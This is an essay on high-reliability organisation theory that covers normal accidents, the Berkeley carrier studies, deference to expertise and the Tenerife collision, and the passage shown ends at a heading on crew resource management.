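# High-reliability organisations: mindfulness, rank and expertise in dangerous work, and what they mean for AI developers

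## What a high-reliability organisation is, and what mindfulness means in it

A high-reliability organisation (HRO) runs hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect from the hazards. The usual examples are nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power stations. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organisations in the mid-1980s. Their work grew into a theory of how people in dangerous jobs notice trouble early and get each decision to the person who knows most about it. Hospitals and fire services have since tried to adopt HRO methods, and some writers on AI safety want AI developers to do the same. Scholars still dispute the theory. Much of its evidence comes from case studies, and a rival school holds that no form of organisation can rule out a serious accident with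 some technologies.

### Normal accidents

The rival school came first, with *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with a certain combination of properties, however hard people try to run them safely. His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, traces the idea to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed there. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures alone, but together they produced a state that nobody had foreseen. The instrument readings were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse. More than half of the core melted, and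 Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest.

Perrow explained such accidents by two properties of the system. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts of the system can affect each other in ways its operators neither expect nor immediately see. It arises where one component serves several others, where processes feed back into each other, or where operators have to infer the state of the plant from indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex because trouble in one stage can turn up somewhere else. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a failure in the middle does not interact in a surprising way with a failure near the end.

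A system is tightly coupled when one event follows another so fast, or so rigidly, that there is little slack for correction. The process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and the only spare capacity is what the designers built in. A university is loosely coupled: another teacher can stand in for an absent one, students can take courses in a different order, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. According to *Normal Accidents*, a note on the US government's patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

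The two dimensions form a grid.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear reactor |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what has happened but cannot stop the failure from spreading. In a reactor they may be unable to do either, because small failures can combine in an unforeseen way and the effects can spread before anybody has worked out what is going on. Perrow calls this a system accident. He also calls it "normal", meaning that it is inherent in the system, not that it is common. He thinks most accidents are component failures that people could have prevented, including the gas leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl, the loss of the shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He recommends abandoning, sharply cutting back or redesigning complex, tightly coupled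 systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

Perrow also saw a problem of authority in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. Tight coupling means that events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole, so decisions should be made centrally. But when a system is complex, decisions should be local, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. He thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to do both at once. Much of high-reliability theory is an answer to this dilemma.

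### The Berkeley project

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, studied how organisations with a disposition to fail had managed not to, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Karl Weick, a psychologist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them and became the theory's best-known author; he died in May 2026, aged 89 (Butcher, 2026). The group chose to study the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. They opened the project with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organisations found that they faced much the same challenges.

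The researchers gathered this evidence through intensive case studies in the field, because they found formal interviews and questionnaires of little value in places where they did not yet know what to ask. Case studies are useful for discovering practices that no manual records, but much less suited to testing what those practices achieve. Roberts concedes that in most research in the field, researchers still start by deciding which organisations are, or should be, highly reliable, and then look at what people do there. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether less reliable organisations had the same habits. Weick and Sutcliffe (2015), in *Managing the Unexpected*, the third edition of a book that brought the theory to managers, note that all three of the original organisations later turned out to be the best of their class.

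Roberts adds that the team knew little of the organisations' history, so it could not always tell a useful habit from one that no longer served a purpose. She illustrates this with an apocryphal story about an artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. One man stood aside at every shot with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the stance was left over from holding the horses.

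The group also did not settle on a definition. In 1990 Roberts proposed calling an organisation an HRO if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would pass this test, and that the systems in the Berkeley studies were not the complex, tightly coupled kind that Perrow considered dangerous anyway. Rochlin's 1993 criteria describe the constraints on these organisations more than their record. The organisations must perform at a high level and be safe at the same time, they cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output, and they cannot learn their central task by trial and error, because the first error may leave no chance to try again.

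### Collective mindfulness and its five processes

People have to learn from small problems when a disaster would do too much harm to serve as a lesson. *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), by Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, brought together existing case studies to explain how they do this. The paper called it collective mindfulness, meaning a group's shared habit of noticing small discrepancies and acting on them early. The term describes how people work together and has nothing to do with meditation. Psych Safety's summary, also titled *Organizing for High Reliability* and part of an online guide to safety research, stresses that mindfulness requires both awareness of detail and the capacity to act on it.

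In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, the psychologist James Reason explains why Weick and his co-authors thought it a mistake to look for reliability in unvarying routine, as managers usually do. A routine cannot cope with an event it wasn't written for. People in an HRO vary what they do from moment to moment but watch and interpret the work in a consistent way. In a conventional efficient organisation, activity is stable but people's understanding of it varies, and the differences come to light around a serious accident. Weick had earlier called reliability a "dynamic non-event" because constant small adjustments produce an outcome in which nothing happens, so nobody notices them.

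Weick and Sutcliffe observe in the second edition of *Managing the Unexpected* (2007) that trouble is hard to spot but easy to treat at the start, and becomes easier to spot but harder to treat later. To act early, people therefore need to respond strongly to a weak signal, meaning a small or ambiguous sign of trouble that is easy to explain away, but most people respond weakly.

The book's main illustration is the Cerro Grande fire. In May 2000 a crew at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico set out to burn 300 acres to remove fuel that might feed a larger wildfire. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres, destroyed 235 homes and did about $1 billion of damage in and around Los Alamos. Weick and Sutcliffe analysed it already knowing the outcome, and the official board of inquiry found the crew's judgements not unreasonable given the information they had before the burn. The case clearly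 illustrates what each of the five processes would have people look for, but it cannot show that an organisation with all five would have contained the fire.

Preoccupation with failure means that people treat any lapse or near miss as a possible symptom of something wrong with the whole system. In practice, this involves rewarding people who report their own mistakes. The 1999 paper describes an engineer who received champagne for admitting a costly error, and a sailor who earned a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although the report grounded all aircraft. It also draws on research by Amy Edmondson, who found in 1996 that better-led nursing units reported more errors because their staff were more open about them, so a low count of reported errors is poor evidence of safety. At Cerro Grande, one edge of the first strip of fire proved hard to put out, which suggested a livelier fire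 than the plan assumed. Around midnight, the burn boss, Mike Powell, sent most of an exhausted crew down the mountain, which left him with six people. He phoned people he knew to find more help, and got two.

All organised work requires people to simplify. Reluctance to simplify is the habit of doing so slowly and deliberately, and of suspecting any event that looks familiar. Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout from the Finnish transport agency based on the 2001 edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, describes how staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had not yet experienced or deduced every way the plant could fail. The handout also recommends adversarial reviews, in which colleagues set out to challenge an interpretation. A scoring error contributed to what went wrong at Cerro Grande. Powell rated the difficulty of each element of the burn on a scale of 1,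 2 and 3 instead of the correct 1, 3 and 5. The wrong scale was on the Internet, and nobody at the five federal agencies concerned had noticed. His total put the burn's complexity at low to moderate. The same judgements on the right scale would have put it at moderate to high, and he was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn.

Sensitivity to operations is attention to how the work is going, whatever the plan or the budget assumes. It was lacking at Cerro Grande on the morning after the ignition, when officials argued over which agency would pay for a fresh crew while the fire grew. In a hospital, it often means arranging the whole system to support the carer at the bedside, who sees changes in the patient first. It also depends on relations between people, since managers cannot know about a warning sign that a frightened employee keeps quiet about. According to Weick and Sutcliffe,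 reliability tends to rise when people see a close call as danger that happened to look like safety, and to fall when they take it as proof that the safeguards work.

Even good anticipation sometimes fails, so HROs also practise recovery. Weick and Sutcliffe call this commitment to resilience. By their account, HROs make errors too, but they can keep them small and improvise ways to carry on working. People prepare by rehearsing worst cases, training well beyond their normal duties and forming temporary networks to deal with a particular problem. They also need to agree on whether they are in normal, high-tempo or crisis mode, because each calls for different action. Fatigue makes people less resilient. The firefighters who stayed on the mountain had worked for nearly thirty hours when relief came, although the normal limit was sixteen, and they could no longer deal with spot fires as a fresh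 crew might have.

Deference to expertise means letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. In practice, an organisation lets the people closest to an urgent problem settle it and gives them what they need. At three in the morning Powell, who was watching the fire, asked the regional dispatch centre for twenty more firefighters. The temporary dispatcher answered that he could not approve the request and would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at seven.

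Weick and Sutcliffe sort the five principles by purpose. Preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations serve anticipation, which means noticing a problem while it is still small. Commitment to resilience and deference to expertise serve containment once a problem has arrived. The two groups overlap, since an expert may also be the first to notice a weak signal.

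### Sensemaking

All five processes depend on people being able to form some idea of what is happening to them. Weick calls this sensemaking, which means working out what is going on while acting in it. He had developed the idea since the 1960s, and restated it with Sutcliffe and Obstfeld in *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (2005). In their account, people facing confusing events ask what the story is, and then what to do next. They cannot wait for an accurate account, so they work with a plausible one. They name what they have noticed, act on it, and see from the results whether the name still fits.

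Theorists usually describe decision-making as starting later, when a person already has a set of options and has to choose among them. Students of sensemaking ask how the person came to see those options and no others. When Powell's side finally got through to the dispatch centre at half past seven, the dispatcher asked whether they were declaring an escaped fire. They replied that they were trying to prevent it from becoming one. The dispatcher said he could not release a crew until they declared it escaped. The two sides were disagreeing about what kind of event this was and what the rules said about it, rather than weighing the costs and benefits of sending twenty firefighters. Once they settled those two questions, the decision would more or less follow.

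An accident investigator who looks only at decisions will find a person who chose wrongly and may recommend better training, while one who looks at sensemaking will ask why the choice seemed reasonable at the time. Mindfulness keeps an interpretation open to correction, so that a group looks again at an odd event instead of explaining it away as something familiar. Sensemaking is a broad idea, however, and Psych Safety's *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* warns that it explains more after the fact than it predicts beforehand.

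### What deference to expertise does and does not mean

In 1999 Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld called the fifth process "underspecification of structures", meaning that an organisation leaves partly open who decides what, so that a problem can reach the person able to solve it. *Managing the Unexpected* recast it as deference to expertise. The new name is easier to teach because it describes something people do, including the direction in which authority should move, rather than a gap in the organisation chart. But it can be misread as meaning that everybody should obey the experts, whereas the old term might have been taken as a call for looser hierarchies in general.

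Roberts reports that in the original three high-reliability organisations, the hierarchy made decisions in routine operations, but decisions moved to people with expertise during emergencies and at times of high tempo. Rank remains useful even then, because somebody has to supply the crew, money or permission that the expert needs. Sutcliffe told AHRQ PSNet that reliability takes a combination of top-down and bottom-up authority. The theory's answer to Perrow's dilemma is that the organisation is centralised at some times and decentralised at others, and its members know when to switch. Whether people can make the switch under pressure has to be judged from the cases.

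Expertise here depends on the particular problem and moment rather than on credentials, so the person who has it may be junior. Reason retells what the researcher Jane Carthey observed during heart surgery on a baby. The surgeon, distracted, left a swab inside the patient. The scrub nurse knew far less about surgery than the surgeon, but she knew from her count that a swab was missing. She said so repeatedly, yet the surgeon went on operating. After ten minutes she said she would hand over no more instruments. The surgeon then had to look, and found the swab, which had been pressing on a coronary artery.

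Long experience does not guarantee expertise either. Weick remarks that people often have the same experience over and over and learn little from it. Even a real expert can receive too much deference. Paul Gleason, a renowned wildland firefighter, took charge at Cerro Grande on the morning after the ignition. By Weick and Sutcliffe's account, he made good decisions, many of which nobody carried out. They also raise the possibility, which they call remote, that others on the mountain watched the fire less closely because they assumed Gleason would see anything wrong. He knew that he could miss things, but the people around him may have stopped trusting their own impressions, which may have included details of the fire that he needed.

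## Aircraft carriers: how decisions move to the person who knows

The claim that decisions should move to whoever knows most rests heavily on what the Berkeley researchers saw on the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) judged that flight operations at sea ran closer to the limit than anything else they were studying. Civil air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, and few leave the job in a given year. A carrier crew lands jets on a short, moving runway with fuel and live weapons close by, and many of the crew are new to the work. One senior officer told the researchers to picture San Francisco Airport reduced to a single short, rocking runway and run by 20-year-olds.

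Even parking aircraft is difficult. If the crew put them in the wrong places, the deck can "lock", so that nothing on it can move. One of the researchers tried the job on the deck handlers' scale model and locked the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft over the side.

Almost the whole crew changes about every forty months, and half the officers change every year. The Navy trains its officers as generalists, so many arrive new to their job as well as to the ship. Replacements arrive even during deployments. About every eighteen months, the crew has to rebuild flight operations almost from nothing in a long training period called a workup. Manuals are of limited help because no two carriers are quite alike and most of the knowledge of how the tasks fit together is unwritten. The researchers doubted that any one person in the Navy knew all the tasks.

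A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, with clear chains of command and more power to enforce orders than any civilian employer has. The researchers often saw the constant formal orders and salutes they had expected, but not during flight operations, when people of very different ranks worked together almost as colleagues.

### Bringing one aircraft aboard

An aircraft lands on a carrier by catching a steel wire with a hook under its tail. An arresting-gear engine below the deck absorbs the pull. The crew must set each of the carrier's four arresting engines for the speed and weight of the approaching aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the wire can tear the hook out of the aircraft. If it is too light, the aircraft can roll slowly off the end of the deck into the sea.

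The crew therefore begins by identifying the aircraft. Landing signal officers, who guide the pilot in from a platform at the back of the ship, help with this, according to Stars and Stripes' *Investigators piece together what caused Kitty Hawk jet accident*. Four teams, each in its own compartment, then set the engines by hand, so one team's slip can affect only one engine. A mistake affecting all four would have to come from the tower, where the crew has further checks. People in the tower and on the signal officers' platform repeat the settings aloud, and as many as a dozen others around the ship may be listening.

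The researchers at first took this talk for chatter. They later realised that experienced sailors hardly followed the words, but knew what a correct recovery sounded like and reacted almost at once to anything that did not fit. Many of the sailors also knew each other's jobs, so they could recognise mistakes in work that was not their own.

Meanwhile, other people watch the landing area. Until the previous aircraft is out of the way and the wire is back in place, a signal officer holds his hands up to show that the deck is not ready. If something is in the way or the approach looks wrong, he waves the aircraft off, and the pilot adds power, flies round and tries again. The air boss, the officer who runs flight operations from the tower, can also order a wave-off.

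Sailors who command nobody have a similar power. Rochlin and colleagues found that even the lowest-ranking person on the deck had both the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately in the right circumstances. This recognised right to halt an operation without first getting permission is called stop authority. Officers might later review the sailor's judgement and even criticise it, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him in public if he was right. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* quotes a captain of the Carl Vinson saying that "every person can save the boat".

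The rule suits a flight deck partly because a false alarm there usually does little harm. An unnecessary wave-off uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, whereas a missed warning can lead to the loss of an aircraft and several lives. A wave-off is riskier when the pilot is short of fuel, and in many other kinds of dangerous work every stoppage is expensive.

Serious errors in setting the arresting gear were very rare. In April 1987, with the researchers aboard, the carrier Enterprise took its 250,000th arrested landing, which meant the arresting-gear engines had been set about a million times. The ship had no record of a wrong setting that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced aviation boatswains, who specialise in deck and arresting gear, and chief petty officers, the most senior enlisted sailors, thought that six or seven such errors had occurred in the whole US fleet in twenty years.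 From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one serious error per million settings.

These figures are weak evidence of how Enterprise compared with other carriers. If errors occur at random at the fleet's average rate, an ordinary ship has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a million settings without one. The fleet-wide count also came from people's memories. The Navy did not document errors that somebody corrected in time, although a theory that treats every near miss as information needs that count most. Without it, nobody could tell how often the cross-checks had saved an aircraft, or whether crews were making more mistakes than before.

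Checks made during the approach also cannot find every fault. A dozen people listening for a wrong setting may all hear the right one while the cable itself is about to fail. In January 2005, an arresting wire snapped aboard the carrier Kitty Hawk, injuring six people and sending a fighter into the sea. Navy officials told Stars and Stripes that a series of small errors had caused it. Paradies (2025), writing for a company that sells accident-investigation methods, lists a more recent case in which a carrier lost an aircraft because an arresting cable was badly maintained.

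### Three modes of authority

Officers on a carrier may change roles many times in one day of flying. One officer on an admiral's staff suggested to the researchers that the ship had several forms of organisation, laid over the formal one as the work required. La Porte and Paula Consolini developed this idea in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), which distinguishes three modes of authority.

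In routine work the mode is bureaucratic. People follow standard procedures, and decisions and orders pass along the chain of command. When the tempo rises, as it does when many aircraft have to take off and land in a short time, the mode becomes collegial. Events move too fast for questions to go up the chain and back. Skill counts for more and rank for less, and officers take advice from chief petty officers who have spent years on one speciality. When the pressure eases, people return to the routine mode. The pace of the work triggers both changes, and everyone on the deck can see it, so nobody has to announce them.

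The third mode is for emergencies. A recognisable event, such as a fire on deck, triggers duties that the crew has assigned and rehearsed beforehand. The crew has no time to discuss who should lead, and doesn't need to. Expertise still matters, but the Navy mostly deferred to it in advance, when it decided who would do what.

Switching between modes partly resolves Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. But the emergency mode depends on somebody having foreseen that kind of emergency. Perrow was most worried about small failures that combine in unforeseen ways, and a crew has no rehearsed plan for these. It would have to fall back on the skill and improvisation of the collegial mode, perhaps without knowing which skills the problem needed.

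The line between routine and high-tempo work is also less clear in the earlier fieldwork. Rochlin and colleagues describe planning the next day's flying, a routine task, as a long argument among people from many units, in person and by telephone. Each officer resisted demands that would endanger his own unit and pressed the others for what he needed. A superior settled the matter by direct order only when they deadlocked, which was rare.

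In *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (1994), Roberts, Stout and Halpern described decisions as migrating up the ranks as well as down. A problem may go down to a specialist who understands the equipment, or up to an officer who can see its effect on the rest of the ship. Deference to expertise on a carrier is therefore different from simply delegating decisions to the lowest level.

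Senior people keep watching after a decision has moved down. Roberts calls this management by exception. Managers attend to the larger picture, monitor others' decisions, and step in only when they see that something is about to go wrong. Similarly, fairly junior officers made crucial decisions in the ship's Combat Direction Center, from which the crew would fight a battle. Their seniors gave considerable oversight even in calm periods, and several people were present only to keep track of what the others were doing. Carriers also used a "buddy system", in which one crew member watched what another did.

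Rank, which Rochlin and colleagues call a lubricant, helped make this informality possible. Everyone knew where everyone else stood, so an officer could take a chief's advice without losing his standing. The researchers rarely saw people hoard information or undermine each other, which they thought was common in civilian organisations. Although officers of the same rank competed with each other, their prospects depended partly on how well the whole unit performed.

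### Heedful interrelating

The three modes describe who decides, but they do not explain how hundreds of people, most of whom cannot see each other, coordinate their actions from second to second. In *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts (1993) explained this coordination as a collective mind, which they defined as "a pattern of heedful interrelations of actions in a social system". They used "mind" to describe the way people connect what they do, and did not mean that a crew has thoughts of its own.

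Heedful interrelating has three parts. Contributing means doing one's own piece of the work. Representing means keeping in mind the whole and how one's own actions connect to other people's. Subordinating means fitting one's contribution to what the joint action needs.

A sailor who sets one of the arresting-gear engines contributes to the recovery. He represents the recovery if he understands that a pilot is relying on the number he sets, that three other teams are doing the same job, and that the tower will check it. He subordinates his work to the recovery if he sets the engine at a time and in a way that lets the others check it, even if another way would suit him better. A sailor who sets the right number without thinking about the rest still contributes, but he is less likely to notice when the number does not match the approaching aircraft.

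The term "heed" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Collective Mind in Organizations*, Weick and Roberts use it to mean acting carefully, critically, attentively and with purpose, and they expect errors to fall as heedful interrelating rises. They also distinguish a group's development from that of its collective mind. People may have worked together for years and still act with little heed for each other. This helps to explain how a carrier can perform well with a constantly changing crew. New arrivals need to learn how their work connects with other people's, which can take much less time than becoming a long-established team.

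Weick wrote elsewhere that some people can simulate the whole group in their heads, use that to guide what they do, and take over a role that somebody else has left. He and Roberts had also found that people who avoided accidents in flight operations made sure they had a way out before getting into anything. The wave-off is one such way out, because it lets the crew call off a landing very late in the approach and try again.

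Heed is difficult to test, though, because an observer who already knows how a landing went will easily find care or carelessness towards others to explain it. To show that heed reduces errors, researchers would need to measure it before they knew the outcome, on good days and bad ones. The idea describes coordination better than older accounts that stop at rules and orders, but its link to accident rates is still a hypothesis.

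### What made it possible

Carrier crews train constantly, and Rochlin and colleagues compared the ship to a huge school in which nearly everyone was both a teacher and a pupil. A lieutenant commander might be learning his present job, training his juniors and preparing for his next post in the same week. High turnover did harm, because people left as soon as they were competent and took some improvements with them. But it also forced the crew to keep explaining the work, and newcomers questioned habits that a stable crew might have stopped noticing. Chief petty officers, many of whom had served for years on similar ships, provided continuity.

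The crew also shared procedures proven by long use. The Navy's written rules for flying recorded past errors, so they were a better guide to what to avoid than to how to do the job well. Crews changed a procedure only after some unit had shown that the new way worked at sea. They still marked radar data with grease pencils and set the indicators for the arresting cables by hand.

People could speak up without much fear for their careers. Superiors publicly rewarded two people for interrupting the work, one with congratulations on the flight deck and the other, the sailor described earlier who reported his own lost tool, with a commendation.

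All of this takes money and time at sea. The Berkeley group followed one carrier whose workup the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish its training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. The crew completed the exercise, with some adjustment by the referees, but was unhappy with its own performance, and the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This is a single case, and the judgement of risk was the researchers' own, but it is among the most useful evidence in the study because it shows similar people working under the same rules with less preparation.

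Finally, everyone agreed that the main goal was to launch the aircraft and get them all back, but they still had plenty to argue about. More flying left less time for maintenance, and more aircraft made the deck more crowded and dangerous. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) object that high-reliability research confuses reliability with safety, and the crowded deck illustrates the difference. Extra aircraft make the ship more reliable as a fighting force, since it can lose some and carry on, but they make each movement on deck more hazardous. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off and added that the Navy would accept more risk in war.

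The researchers also noticed that the Navy was a "can-do" organisation, whose officers were reluctant to say they were not ready unless things had already gone badly wrong. Although a young sailor could stop a landing in seconds, a captain found it much harder to tell his superiors that the ship needed another two weeks to prepare.

### How much the carrier studies can show

By 1987, the group had followed two carriers, Carl Vinson and Enterprise, under four captains, through their training and across the Pacific to the South China Sea. Roberts had also watched the first sea trials of a third, Theodore Roosevelt. The researchers wrote that they had spent "considerable time" aboard but did not say how many days, and they called their conclusions preliminary and their exposure limited. But they saw the crews both in training and at full tempo, which let them observe practices that nobody had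 written down. Bourrier, in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, credits this kind of fieldwork with reviving the study of high-risk organisations by turning attention to their normal operations.

The researchers were there as the Navy's guests. According to *The Carrier*, on the naval aviation website Remembered Sky, Captain Tom Mercer brought Roberts aboard the Carl Vinson in 1985. Mercer later joined a podcast discussion of the research, Talking About Organizations' *With Special Guest U.S. Navy Rear Admiral Tom Mercer*. In the 1987 article, the researchers thanked the Navy as a "gracious host" and warned against cutting sea time, which the Navy was likely to welcome. None of this shows that they softened their findings, and they did report the shortened workup and the reluctance to admit unreadiness. But a captain who invites academics aboard probably has some confidence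 in what they will see.

The studies also lacked a comparison with carriers that performed worse, so stop authority, cross-checking and migrating decisions may be standard across the US Navy. Rochlin and colleagues said that their comparisons with other organisations were far from complete. They predicted that the Soviet Navy, which had a more rigid structure and trained its sailors less on the job, would need several workups of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and would lose lives in the process. The Soviet Union later began building a nuclear-powered carrier, but it was never finished.

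A rougher comparison within the US Navy is between a carrier's flight deck and its navigation bridge. Roberts concedes that the project studied only parts of larger organisations, and flight operations are only one part of what a carrier does. Enterprise had a fine landing record but had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought the grounding might have been partly due to a difficult exercise that combined two the Navy usually held separately. They also noted that the bridge worked under more formal and traditional rules than the deck, and Roberts thought that stop authority would help there too. Paradies describes a later collision between a carrier and a merchant ship near the Suez Canal. The Navy's investigators blamed poor seamanship by the officer of the deck and a navigator who had abdicated his responsibility.

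The submarine Greeneville, which struck a Japanese fishing vessel in 2001, is a still closer test because its crew already had a duty to speak. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, reports that the sonar operator and the fire-control technician did not question their commanding officer, although their job descriptions required them to. By its account, the crew went from high reliability to low reliability within hours. Both men served in the same Navy and under the same ranks as the carrier sailors, but their written duty to object was not enough to make them do it that day.

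## Tenerife and after: captains, crews and training people to speak up

Like the crew of the Greeneville, airline crews have sometimes kept quiet, or spoken too softly, when a commander was making a mistake. Airlines have responded mainly with training called crew resource management (CRM), which teaches flight crews to share information, question the captain and use everyone's knowledge. It grew out of several accidents in the 1970s in which somebody in the cockpit knew or suspected what was wrong. The best known is the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, on 27 March 1977. It killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history.

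### The collision

KLM flight 4805 from Amsterdam and Pan Am flight 1736 from Los Angeles and New York were both flying to Las Palmas, on the neighbouring island of Gran Canaria, when a bomb exploded in the terminal there and they were diverted to Tenerife. *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how diverted aircraft filled the small airport at Los Rodeos and blocked the taxiway beside the runway.

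When Las Palmas reopened, the Pan Am crew was ready to leave, but the KLM aircraft was blocking the way. The KLM captain had let his passengers off and then took on 55,500 litres of fuel for a flight of about 25 minutes. Investigators believed he wanted to avoid a long wait for fuel at Las Palmas before flying home.

He also had a deadline. Dutch captains used to have wide discretion to extend a crew's working day, but new rules set rigid limits and exposed captains who broke them to prosecution. The rules were so complicated that a crew could not work out its own limit in the cockpit. The captain radioed KLM's office in Amsterdam, which told him there would probably be no problem if he took off before a certain time.

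Meanwhile, the weather was getting worse. Low clouds blow across Los Rodeos and can change the visibility within moments. Seventeen minutes before the accident, visibility was two to three kilometres. About five minutes before, it was 300 metres. The controllers could see neither aircraft. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so the controllers sent the KLM crew along the runway to turn round at the far end, and told the Pan Am crew to follow and leave by the third exit. The Pan Am crew was unsure which exit this was and asked again. Their aircraft was still on the runway when the KLM aircraft had finished its turn.

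Before takeoff, a crew needs an air traffic control (ATC) clearance, which sets out the route, and a separate takeoff clearance, which allows the aircraft to start its run. NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes*, an annotated transcript, identifies the KLM cockpit crew as Captain Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, First Officer Klaas Meurs and Flight Engineer Willem Schreuder. At the end of the runway, Meurs said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance." The captain replied that he knew, and told him to ask for it.

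The controller read out the route, which included the words "right turn after takeoff". Meurs was still reading it back when the captain released the brakes. Meurs ended with a phrase that sounds on the tape like "we're now at takeoff". The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was in position and answered "okay". Two seconds later he told the KLM crew to stand by for takeoff. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions overlapped, and for three or four seconds a whistling noise in the KLM cockpit made both hard to hear.

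The next exchange was audible. The controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they had left the runway, and they agreed. Schreuder asked, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain didn't catch the question, so Schreuder asked again whether the Pan American was clear. The captain answered with an emphatic yes. Neither of the others objected further, and the two aircraft collided about thirteen seconds after Schreuder repeated his question. All 248 people on the KLM aircraft died, along with 335 of the 396 on the Pan Am aircraft.

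*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978) gives the captain's actions as the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway, and told his flight engineer that the other aircraft had left it. The report also lists contributing factors, including his growing tension, the clouds, the overlapping transmissions and the loose wording of both the first officer and the tower. The controller misunderstood the first officer's message, which was easy to do. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower tape together, hardly any of them realised that the first officer was announcing a takeoff.

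### Weick's chain of causes

Weick reanalysed the accident in "The Vulnerable System" (1990). According to Psych Safety's summary, also titled *The Vulnerable System*, he saw Tenerife as a prototype of how systems become vulnerable rather than as the story of one arrogant captain. Several ordinary processes combined so that small errors multiplied and spread.

His chain starts with interrupted routines. The bomb, the crowded airport and the fog stopped people from doing familiar work in the usual way, while the delay made them depend more closely on one another. An interruption raises stress, which narrows attention to whatever seems most urgent, so people miss other things.

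They also fall back on older habits. McCreary, Pollard and colleagues (1998), in *Human Factors*, retell Weick's argument that the captain reverted to the habits of an instructor. He had been an instructor for more than ten years and had only recently returned to flying routes. In a simulator, the instructor also acts as controller and issues the takeoff clearance himself. On this account, the first officer and flight engineer went back to deferring to him. The Pan Am crew followed the controller's instructions instead of negotiating, although they would have preferred to stay off the active runway.

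At this point the three crew members stop working as a group, and each is occupied with his own task. According to McCreary and colleagues, research on individuals finds that moderate stress improves performance and more stress damages it, whereas groups that function well tend to keep improving as stress increases. A crew that no longer works as a group loses this advantage when it needs it.

Finally, rank distorts what people say, which can leave a captain knowing less than his crew. The captain had recently tested Meurs's competence in a check flight and might do so again. According to a linguistic analysis of the recording, Meurs softened his requests by phrasing them as questions and adding qualifications.

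The cockpit recording supports some of this. The Spanish investigators heard signs of anxiety about time and visibility, and thought the captain "seemed a little absent" from what people around him were saying. They also found that the crew had carried out its checklists properly. The recording confirms that both junior men raised doubts and that neither pressed them once the aircraft was moving.

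McCreary and colleagues go too far in saying that neither man challenged the captain. Meurs had stopped him half a minute before the captain released the brakes, and Schreuder asked his question twice. But nobody told the captain outright that he had no takeoff clearance.

The recording cannot show why the captain took off without clearance or why his crew did not stop him. The Spanish investigators suggested that his great prestige had "perhaps" made it hard for the others to imagine him making such a mistake. Weick's idea that he reverted to an instructor's habits is also an inference. A tired captain in a hurry could have mistaken a route clearance containing the word "takeoff" for permission to go, even if he had never been an instructor. Meurs may have made the same mistake and so had no objection to hold back.

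The Spanish report also says that the bomb and the refuelling should not count as direct factors, although Weick's chain starts with the bomb. Weick was asking what had made the crew's actions likely, and a single accident cannot answer that. Three other aircraft that had been parked in front of the KLM aircraft left Tenerife safely that afternoon. Their crews' routines had also been interrupted, although those crews may have had better visibility.

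Rank came to matter more at Tenerife as the pressure rose, whereas on a carrier's flight deck it matters less as the tempo rises. McCreary and colleagues cite a survey of research on crises, which found that in rigidly structured groups decisions become more centralised, criticism has to wait until the crisis is over, and leaders consult only the people they already trust. Carrier crews spend months practising a different response, but few airline crews in 1977 had any training in it.

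### Portland and the start of crew resource management

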